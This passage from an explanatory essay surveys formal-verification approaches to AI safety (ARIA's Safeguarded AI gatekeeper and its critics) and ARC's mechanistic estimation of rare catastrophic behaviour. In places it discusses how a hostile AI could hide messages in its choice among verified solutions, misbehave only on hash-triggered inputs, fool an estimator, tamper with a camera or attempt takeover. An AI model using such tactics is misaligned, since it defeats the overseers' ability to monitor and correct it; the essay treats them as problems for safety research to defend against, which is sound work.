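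Suppose that a storm can add 0.6 in one step. From a level of 10, the next level can be 9 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 10.1, and the tank overflows. If the storm lasts and the AI keeps the inlet fully open, even an empty tank overflows at the 23rd step. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the disturbance never exceeds 0.2, and whoever chose that limit set it too low.

The specification can also be flawed. An AI that kept the inlet shut would satisfy it, but the people who rely on the tank would run out of water. The proof removes the need to trust the AI, but people must trust the world model and the specification instead.

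Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong at any given step with probability at most ε, then a system proved safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000 and the system acts once an hour, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The proposal also includes software that monitors whether the model still fits the observations, and a simple backup controller that can take over. The tank's monitor could calculate the disturbance from each new reading. If it found 0.6 when the level was 6, the backup could shut the inlet, keeping the level from passing 9.6 even in the storm. But if the first burst of 0.6 came when the tank was already full, the monitor would detect the error only as the water spilled.

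### The claim that only proof will do

A year earlier, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a much stronger claim. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argued that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can control. They imagine a world in which powerful chips run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety, and in which drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories act only when given proofs. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the software that checks the proof. Humans would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them find gaps in it.

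Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that the finished programs would be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods during training, and other AI tools would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code. They expect that this step would not reduce performance. An AI might also write out its own knowledge as code, but they admit that this could require a system at least as capable as a human, and that it might be too late by then. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, so they would accept a very high alignment tax.

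"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" bases its claim that there is no other way on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under that theorem, any statement that is true in every situation permitted by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper applies this to computers, which have a finite number of states. If no proof of a computer's safety exists, it argues, some sequence of events must make the computer unsafe, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find that sequence.

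The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that anyone could find or store it. For a large system, even the shortest proof might list more cases than any computer could hold. The theorem also applies only to the formal description. In the tank example, a proof existed and the tank still overflowed. So although a system without a proof might have a dangerous flaw, a proof doesn't show that a system is under control. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, claim more cautiously that guaranteed safe AI belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods.

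*On Controllability of AI* (2020), an earlier survey of reasons for pessimism, quotes and shares the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's doubt that a proof based on today's physics would still be relevant after physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would address this by requiring the system to stay within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate. That seems adequate for a tank or a power grid, where a wrong assumption about the weather is much more likely to cause failure than a wrong law of nature.

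### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's original plan was to build a gatekeeper, a system that would let an AI's proposals take effect only after verifying them. One group of researchers would develop the mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would test the result in real industries. The archived funding calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page show that the agency meant to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, provided it had strong governance and security. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write their full proposals.

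The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that ARIA had chosen nine teams for the industrial trials, two of them led from Oxford. ARIA had suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses.

The trials also had a political purpose. ARIA hoped that if AI could earn money in such industries while meeting mathematical guarantees, governments and companies would agree that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Without such an agreement, a developer that used a gatekeeper would have to compete with others that didn't.

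In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an unusually frank interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed with this. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject all the applicants, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

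ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools. This seems a sensible use of public funds, since a specialised model might have been out of date before it was finished. But the programme now depended on frontier labs for the AI that would write its proofs, and those labs did not have to meet the governance conditions ARIA had set for the non-profit. This matters less for the proofs themselves, because a checker can reject a bad proof regardless of who produced it.

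ARIA cancelled the planned second phase of the industrial trials, although the teams already at work could finish. The programme had hoped to show that a gatekeeper was a much safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. According to the main page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk models openly available, but this had proved false. Companies were already selling access to such models without gatekeepers.

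Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, took over as director. Her *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the revised plan and describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme will instead use AI to produce verified software and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity, until it ends in late 2027. ARIA had set out to influence how people deploy powerful AI, but it now concentrates on making the rest of society harder to attack, regardless of who deploys the AI or how.

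### The precedent in a helicopter

Ammann's main evidence that verified software can withstand real attacks comes from HACMS, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. HACMS teams built flight-control software with machine-checked proofs, including for a crewed helicopter, and expert hackers failed to break into it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

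One of the components was seL4, a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explain that its designers proved that the code does what its specification requires. This rules out whole categories of programming errors that hackers exploit, such as writing data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Fisher and colleagues credit the advance partly to faster computers and more automation, and partly to developing code and proofs together instead of trying to verify existing programs. The slower AI programmes propose the same change in the order of work.

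Few others followed because verification takes so much labour. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proofs have tended to get disproportionately harder as systems grow.

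AI has made attacks easier. Ammann reports that Anthropic's models found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including one that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix errors, but they then have to install each fix on systems that cannot easily be switched off. Verified code could remove an entire class of errors at once. For this reason, Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems increasingly use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires.

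ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on May 20, 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team that builds software can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they produce. By late November ARIA had chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA had not yet reported how well any of them resisted attack.

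The industrial trials have also produced few results. In the project that ARIA features most prominently, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how the chains operate and identified promising uses of AI. ARIA says the team is now working with companies on systems to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time, but gives no figures for either. This work prepares for a test of guaranteed safe AI in industry but does not yet show that it works there.

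### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, the most thorough critic of the approach, thinks it will fail at this point. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects. Engineers verified software on the spacecraft that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain errors in the code but did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. On that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

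Dickson considers biology harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body contains about 36 trillion cells. Nor could anyone measure the starting state of a body accurately enough. Dickson expects no help from human-level AI, since millions of hours of expert human work have not solved these problems, and he thinks superhuman AI would arrive too late.

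Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a safety proof does not need an exact prediction. The world model can be a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps much that could not. For example, a model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it through the surface of a human cell. This would require modelling a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres, but not a whole body or how often a patient coughs. The check would, however, wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

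The tank shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. An engineer who is unsure about the rain can assume a disturbance of up to 0.6 and lower the maximum inflow from 0.5 to 0.4, which restores the proof, since 9 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 10. If she assumes up to 1.0, the AI may add nothing when the tank is at 9. Above 1.0, no proof is possible at that level even with the inlet shut. Engineers can always make a model cautious enough to be true, but at some point it no longer permits anything useful. One critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to expect useful models of this kind. Engineers already model tanks and aircraft controls this way, so the criticism goes too far for those systems, but nobody has shown that it is wrong for viruses.

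Ammann's virus test also covers less than Dickson asked about. A sequence could pass it and still code for a poison or a wheat disease. A commenter on Dickson's essay thought the narrower scope was fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed machines that cannot make certain listed pathogens, rather than machines that can recognise every harm. If the commenter is right, the proof is feasible because the specification does not cover most of the danger.

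Dickson's last objection is that a buyer may receive a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine but have no way of knowing that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to each wire. Ammann would use cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware to link the proof to the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips, so the worry is practical as well as philosophical.

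Ammann thinks the method suits fields that are well understood and not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, and does not consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe. She also limits it to AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics. Her case is fairly strong within those limits, but they exclude most of what frontier labs sell, because a general-purpose assistant deals with open-ended language and unpredictable people. ARIA cited urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for moving the programme to cybersecurity, but that is also the field where Dickson's objections are weakest, because software already consists of symbols.

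### A checker that is allowed to refuse

Even for programs, there are limits that better modelling cannot remove. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an AI agent that can run programs on a computer, and proves that no guardrail can be both sound (it blocks every dangerous program) and complete (it blocks nothing else). A program counts as dangerous here if it behaves in the same way as a known dangerous one, however differently it is written.

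Predicting whether an agent is dangerous can be difficult even when the agent is simple. For example, an agent might start a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. A guardrail would then have to determine whether the first program will finish or run forever. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can do this correctly for every program.

A gatekeeper that requires proof can refuse any program that comes without one, including programs that happen to be safe, so it can be sound without being complete. Franco and Gershenson's theorem does not rule this out, but for any certification method that is never wrong, they also construct a safe agent that the method will never certify. At each step, the agent checks whether the method has certified it. If so, it does something dangerous, and otherwise it does something harmless. Certifying the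 agent would make the certificate false, so a method that is never wrong can't certify it, and the agent remains harmless forever.

Nobody needs to deploy that agent. The theorem shows that a strict gatekeeper will reject some safe systems, but only experience with real systems can settle whether it will reject useful ones. Operators might tolerate a gatekeeper that rejected 1% of good grid schedules, but they would soon switch off one that rejected 99%.

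Franco and Gershenson show that safety can be decided in principle for real computers, because their memory and time are limited, but that the general problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. If an agent remembers 20 entries, each with ten possible values, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses must check about 10²⁰ situations in the worst case, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. Reading the agent's code helps with some agents but not all. The tank has infinitely many possible levels but a one-line proof, because its equation has a simple structure. People who want proofs must therefore design systems with such a structure, as the makers of seL4 did.

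Large language models do not have it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with only a few billion weights is far too large for existing verification tools. That is a good argument against trying to verify the model itself, but a gatekeeper checks what the model proposes. He also objected that the world model merely moves the problem elsewhere, and said he would rather people studied the threats directly. The tank example supports his claim that the problem moves. Moving it can still be worthwhile if that replaces billions of numbers that nobody understands with an equation that a water engineer can criticise.

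Checking proposals gives a hostile AI a new way to send hidden messages. If 1,024 different schedules for a power grid all pass the check, the AI could send ten bits each time through its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof, showing that no other solution meets the requirements. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Many practical problems have several acceptable solutions until somebody adds rules to choose among them, so this protection makes the specification longer.

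The system must also stay safe when the gatekeeper rejects a plan. If it rejects a new drug design, nothing happens, but a power grid still needs a controller after a rejection. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a more cautious backup controller is always available. The gatekeeper has to prove only that the backup could still recover the system after the advanced AI's next couple of steps, and it hands control to the backup as soon as it cannot prove this. Such proofs are much shorter than a proof that the advanced AI will be safe indefinitely. They are possible only where a more cautious way of running the system can bring it back to safety, which is true of many industrial plants but hard to imagine for an AI that is doing scientific research.

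### When proofs become cheap

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for a standard system of mathematics that takes only about 300 lines of code. An AI that produces proofs therefore doesn't need to be trustworthy, as long as the checker is. In 2023 they hoped AI would soon be able to find proofs on a large scale.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and was at first 17.4 million lines long. Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000.

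Software verification has benefited as well. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models had to write programs for more than 12,000 specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Early in 2026, a team that develops Lean used ordinary AI models to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, into Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns exactly the original data.

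If such results carry over to large programs, the 27 person-years that seL4 required will no longer indicate how much work verification takes. Dalrymple also expects frontier labs to train models on ARIA's tools, which will be open source. A coding model can earn a high score by exploiting weak tests, but it cannot satisfy a sound proof checker without covering every case. Training with the tools might therefore make the models' code more reliable. It would also make the models more capable, so a programme that began as a restraint on frontier AI may help advance it.

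Making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone decide what to prove. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis states, so a reader has to check only that the Lean version states the same thing, and the machine can check the rest. There is no such agreement about what most software should do. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem about zlib without compressing anything. The theorem also does not cover what happens when an attacker supplies a damaged file that the compressor never produced. Somebody has to notice each gap and add a theorem to cover it.

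In the programme plan, Ammann recognises that as proofs multiply, the specifications and assumptions become the part that people have to trust. ARIA therefore funds tools that would help people write and examine specifications, for instance by generating surprising cases that a draft would permit. An AI could point out that the specification allows the tank to run dry, or search weather records and report that 0.2 is too low a limit for rain. But an AI that helps write the specification can also leave something out, by mistake or on purpose, and a proof checker cannot detect the omission. Ammann therefore wants human experts to be able to audit every formal model, and lists the reliability of future AI systems among the programme's open questions. Other ARIA researchers are studying how the people a system affects could agree on acceptable risks, such as how often the tank's neighbours would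 accept flooding in order to have enough water.

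## The Alignment Research Center: explaining a neural network before trusting it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, is trying to understand the neural network itself, whereas ARIA's gatekeeper treats the AI system as a black box and checks what it proposes. ARC's researchers think formal proof is too strict a standard for a network with billions of weights, so they are looking for a way to estimate from the weights how often it will do something terrible. METR, which tests AI models, began as a separate group within ARC.

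### What testing can miss

If a model does something catastrophic on one request in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A billion tests have a 63% chance, and reaching 95% would take about three billion. A service that answers a billion requests a day would average about one catastrophe daily.

A million tests without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below three in a million, but that is still 3,000 times the rate in this example. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. AIcrowd, which runs a research contest with ARC, warns that a sufficiently capable AI is unlikely to fall for a "honey-pot", a staged opportunity to misbehave. Ordinary training has the same weakness as testing because it also relies on samples. If the dangerous event never comes up in training, the network isn't trained to avoid it.

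Testers can search for bad inputs instead of waiting for them, but some triggers are too hard to find by searching. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. Imagine a model that misbehaves only when the hash of a request begins with 30 particular bits. Testers would have to try about a billion requests to find one that triggers the misbehaviour. Someone who found this rule in the model's workings could treat the hash as random and estimate the chance that a request triggers the misbehaviour at 1/2³⁰, or about one in a billion, without ever seeing it happen.

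### One unit, without samples

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a unit that computes

max(0, 3a + 4b)

where a and b are independent standard normal variables, meaning bell-curve random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 3a + 4b is also normal. Its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Half the time the sum is negative and the unit outputs zero. The other half of the time it averages 5 × √(2/π) ≈ 3.99. The mean output is half of that:

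5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.995

Someone who didn't know this formula could draw random values of a and b, run them through the unit and average the outputs. The output has a variance of about 8.52, so the standard error after N draws is √(8.52/N). Getting it down to 0.01 takes about 85,000 draws.

For rare outcomes, the difference is much larger. The output exceeds 30 only when the sum is six standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. The normal distribution gives this figure immediately. Sampling would take about a billion draws to produce one such output, and about 100 billion to estimate its frequency to within 10%.

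### Many layers

The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal or independent. Suppose a second unit computes max(0, 4a + 3b), and a unit in the next layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and applies ReLU again. The difference has a mean of zero. Treating the two outputs as independent gives it a variance of 8.52 + 8.52 = 17.04, and the formula above then gives a mean output of 1.65. But the two units share their inputs, and their outputs mostly rise and fall together. Including their covariance of 8.05 reduces the variance to 17.04 − 2 × 8.05 = 0.94 and the estimate to 0.39. The exact answer is 0.28. The remaining error arises because the formula assumes a normal variable, and the difference isn't normal.

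Cumulant propagation, a method that ARC introduced in 2022, makes such corrections systematically. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two variables X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X, Y) is their covariance. Cumulants of third and higher order describe skew and patterns that involve three or more variables at once. For a normal distribution they are all zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal.

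The algorithm first sets K, the highest order of cumulant it will track. It starts from the inputs, whose variances are 1 and whose other cumulants are 0. At each layer, it calculates exactly how the weights change the cumulants, just as the weights 3 and 4 turned two variances of 1 into a variance of 25. It approximates the activation function by rewriting it as a series of polynomials suited to the normal distribution and dropping the terms that matter least. After the last layer, the first-order cumulant is the estimate of the mean output, obtained without running the network on any input.

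This works best in wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Each sum then combines many small, weakly related contributions, so its distribution is close to normal, and the cumulants the algorithm leaves out are usually tiny.

### Results on random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives ARC's main published result. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain network of the kind described above, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The paper studies MLPs with random weights, as a network has before training, and standard normal inputs. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to estimate the expected output of a network with n units per layer to a mean squared error of order ε². The paper's best algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster.

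The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers as the width grows. It assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the target error ε² is at most of order 1/n². ReLU is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues used it in most of their experiments and expect the proof to extend to it. They measured errors against averages over 17 billion samples. For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers (those between input and output), the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

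They also estimated the chance that an internal value would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would have roughly a 1% chance of including one such event. This is the best evidence so far for ARC's central idea, though the network was random and the rare event was just a large internal value.

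These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not optimised the code. Depth is a more basic difficulty, as Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would then multiply this bound by 8ᴷ, or 512 if K is 3.

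ARC has asked outsiders to help through a contest, which it launched with *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest began with networks of 8 layers. On June 18, 2026, the organisers moved to 32 layers and raised the prizes to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). One entry, described in Henry's *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (2026), corrects the estimate after every layer. Anthropic's Claude proposed the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text under Henry's direction. In July, Henry acknowledged that sampling methods were winning on the contest's own measure. Another contestant blamed the fact that each layer passes almost all of its error on to the next.

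ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for estimating averages of random products. One problem is to find the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of each of k random planes, which is also the chance that all k units in a one-layer network are active. Another is to count the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. A third is to calculate the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones, which is the sum of the products from every way of choosing one entry in each row and column. The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies after each step, keeping the information most likely to affect the final average. Apart from logarithmic factors, it roughly matched or beat sampling on the planes and the formulas, but it was further behind on permanents. All of these problems are random and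 highly symmetrical.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with wide networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. It compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, from one moment of training to the next, to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm would drop them. By late 2025 ARC had made what it called substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained, but it had not solved the problem. In 2026 Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. ARC's collection of test cases includes a network with only 432 weights.

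ARC studied small trained language models earlier, with mixed results. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the chance of rare outputs better than plain sampling, as Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, recounts in the talk *Low probability estimation*. These methods did not beat those that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare outputs. ARC's case for its approach therefore rests on triggers that a search cannot find, like the one with the hash function.

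### Two conjectures

ARC's researchers began to make faster progress in 2025, when they adopted sampling as the standard to beat. They set out the reason for expecting to meet it in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, under the name of the matching sampling principle. A network with weights θ receives a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x. The principle states that for every network architecture there is an estimator, G, and for every θ an explanation, π, not much longer than θ itself, such that G meets three requirements at every tolerance ε. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times. It is mechanistic, a term explained below. And its error satisfies

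average over c of (G − true mean)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the output's variance

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network would take, and it must be at least as accurate as their average. The context is random so that π cannot simply contain the answer, since a short π cannot list the answers for an enormous number of contexts.

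ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a fully mathematical conjecture. The working rule is that an estimator must never extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a network takes 20 bits of input, a rough argument suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs and leave its estimate for the rest at 0, giving 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It could give an estimate of 1 only if π contained a reason why the network always outputs 1.

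This is the right attitude towards a network that may be behaving well because it is being watched, though it looks perverse for an honest one. ARC does not expect to beat sampling by much in every case, but its researchers hope that an estimator that can match sampling everywhere would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC has a stronger version of the principle, called "train and explain". For any training algorithm, there should be a second algorithm that tracks the training and produces the explanation π in about the same time as the training takes. This would roughly double the cost of training, an alignment tax of 100%, which ARC considers small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

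The reason to expect explanations to exist is the no-coincidence principle. It holds that whenever a mathematical object behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a structural reason, and that in a suitable formal language this reason is not much longer than a statement of the behaviour. The name comes from a paper by Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, about why mathematicians sometimes believe unproved statements.

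Prime numbers provide an example. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If primes occurred independently, about one in 430 pairs of numbers that differ by two would contain two primes. The actual frequency is about a third higher, because if one number in such a pair is odd then so is the other, and because of similar facts about division by 3, 5 and so on. Mathematicians can explain this frequency even though they haven't proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. ARC wants explanations of this kind for neural networks and doesn't require proofs.

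In an August 31 lecture, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the conjecture. He also used the history of mathematics to argue that explanations may be efficient to find. This second claim is much more doubtful than the first, because mathematicians have usually explained patterns that people noticed by hand, whereas training finds patterns in trillions of weights that no person has looked at.

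### From an estimate to a safer model

ARC hopes to develop a procedure that would start while a model is in training. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer explains how it would work and which parts of it exist so far.

Software would first monitor the training and record each new piece of structure as the weights acquire it. Starting after training could be too late. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it does when run, and a finished network might be scrambled in the same way. The record would capture the structure before it became hidden. If the model learned a fact about chemistry that no human knew, the record would include it, and the estimator could use it to recognise a dangerous plan.

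No method for this step exists yet. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The leading idea is to use compression. The rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that taught itself to play those games. This description is very short but slow to run, so a useful record might also include longer programs that run faster.

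The estimator would then receive the record as advice about which details to track. Estimators that work without advice exist for the random cases described above, but for trained networks ARC has only the partial work on two-layer networks.

The estimator also needs a description of the inputs the model will receive. ARC would learn this from samples, because analysing the network can't show, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. Winer thinks sampling is safe here because, unless somebody poisons the data, nothing has shaped it to fool the model's overseers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. ARC has spent very little time on this step, though Winer believes it has become a set of well-defined technical questions.

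Next, the estimator would calculate the chance of a catastrophe. This requires a program that decides whether an output is catastrophic, perhaps a group of trusted AI models that investigate each output at length. *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example. Suppose the program reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate chances, but seeing all three conditions hold at once would take about 10¹⁸.

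The calculation would fail if the three conditions had a common cause, such as a hidden plan that triggered them all. LawZero's argument, which relies on independent errors, has the same weakness. Winer raises the same problem with looking for deception one unit at a time, since a deceptive plan would lie in how the units interact. The recorded structure must therefore include any such connection. If the record is incomplete, the estimator could give an estimate that looks very precise but is badly wrong.

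Finally, developers would train the model to make the estimate smaller. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. They used their estimate of the error instead of samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates got worse as the network became less random.

Training against an estimate could also teach a model to fool the estimator. A reader raised this worry with Christiano in 2026. He replied that a model can hide its intentions from ordinary training by behaving well on every training example, but an estimate based on how the model works could also penalise what it would do outside those examples. ARC would test any proposed method against a model that was actively trying to defeat it, which is a reasonable requirement, but there is no method to test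 yet.

Somebody must still decide what counts as good behaviour, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. In the approach he finds most plausible, an AI would help users stay safe and learn about the world, and leave hard questions for them to judge later. It would have to produce outcomes they would later judge to be good, without manipulating that judgement. ARC once hoped to detect when a model's results looked good for the wrong reasons, for example because the model had tampered with a camera. Winer says nobody has turned this idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

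### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. He then wrote a detailed series of posts about the obstacles, with ARC's support, and ARC links to them from its site. He thought the work had a decent chance of producing some useful technique along the way, but doubted that it would solve a large part of the alignment problem.

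Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because that is what the training text contains. The full reason is a matter of American history and isn't in the network, so anyone explaining the network has to treat the pairing as a brute fact. Matolcsi asked what would then stop them from also treating "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, which would make the whole exercise useless. Hilton at first hoped to postpone the question, but conceded in the discussion that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it.

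In 2026, Christiano gave ARC's newer answer, which is to aim to explain everything that follows from computation alone. This includes how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, which ARC had once thought it might have to accept without explanation. Only facts about the outside data can go unexplained, preferably simple ones such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's method should not assume it. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 position, although ARC has not shown that a real algorithm would correctly separate the facts that need explaining from those that don't.

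Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would waste effort. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing gravity as the cause of both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the part of the network that plans a deception. ARC proposes to build one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure the network has learned, instead of ranking the things to explain. The estimator would work out details without structure only when a question requires them. Christiano acknowledges that a similar problem of priorities remains in deciding which facts about the data to learn.

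Another objection concerned the way people often explain events by saying that someone competent wanted them to happen. A shop has bread in the morning, for example, because its staff are paid to stock the shelves. If an AI guards a diamond, the explanation "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond" fits both an honest guard and one that has tampered with the camera. The problem gets worse if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Christiano agreed, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee the alignment of any systems that an aligned AI built. The aligned AI would have to solve that problem itself, perhaps with ARC's techniques.

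Christiano also expected an explanation to be a huge mathematical object that no person could read, and that would never include the statement that a model is trying to take over. But people could use the estimator to judge how likely an investigation of an incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when a takeover attempt begins. He added that this fails if the AI can take over in a way that even an investigation would miss.

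These replies make the plan easier to test but also more ambitious. In 2025 ARC could hope that explaining only the dangerous parts of a network would be enough. Now it needs to explain all of the network's structure. According to Christiano, a chess network would be about as hard to explain as a language model, apart from the problem of unknown inputs.

### Christiano's backup plan

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, after working on AI safety for the US government. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

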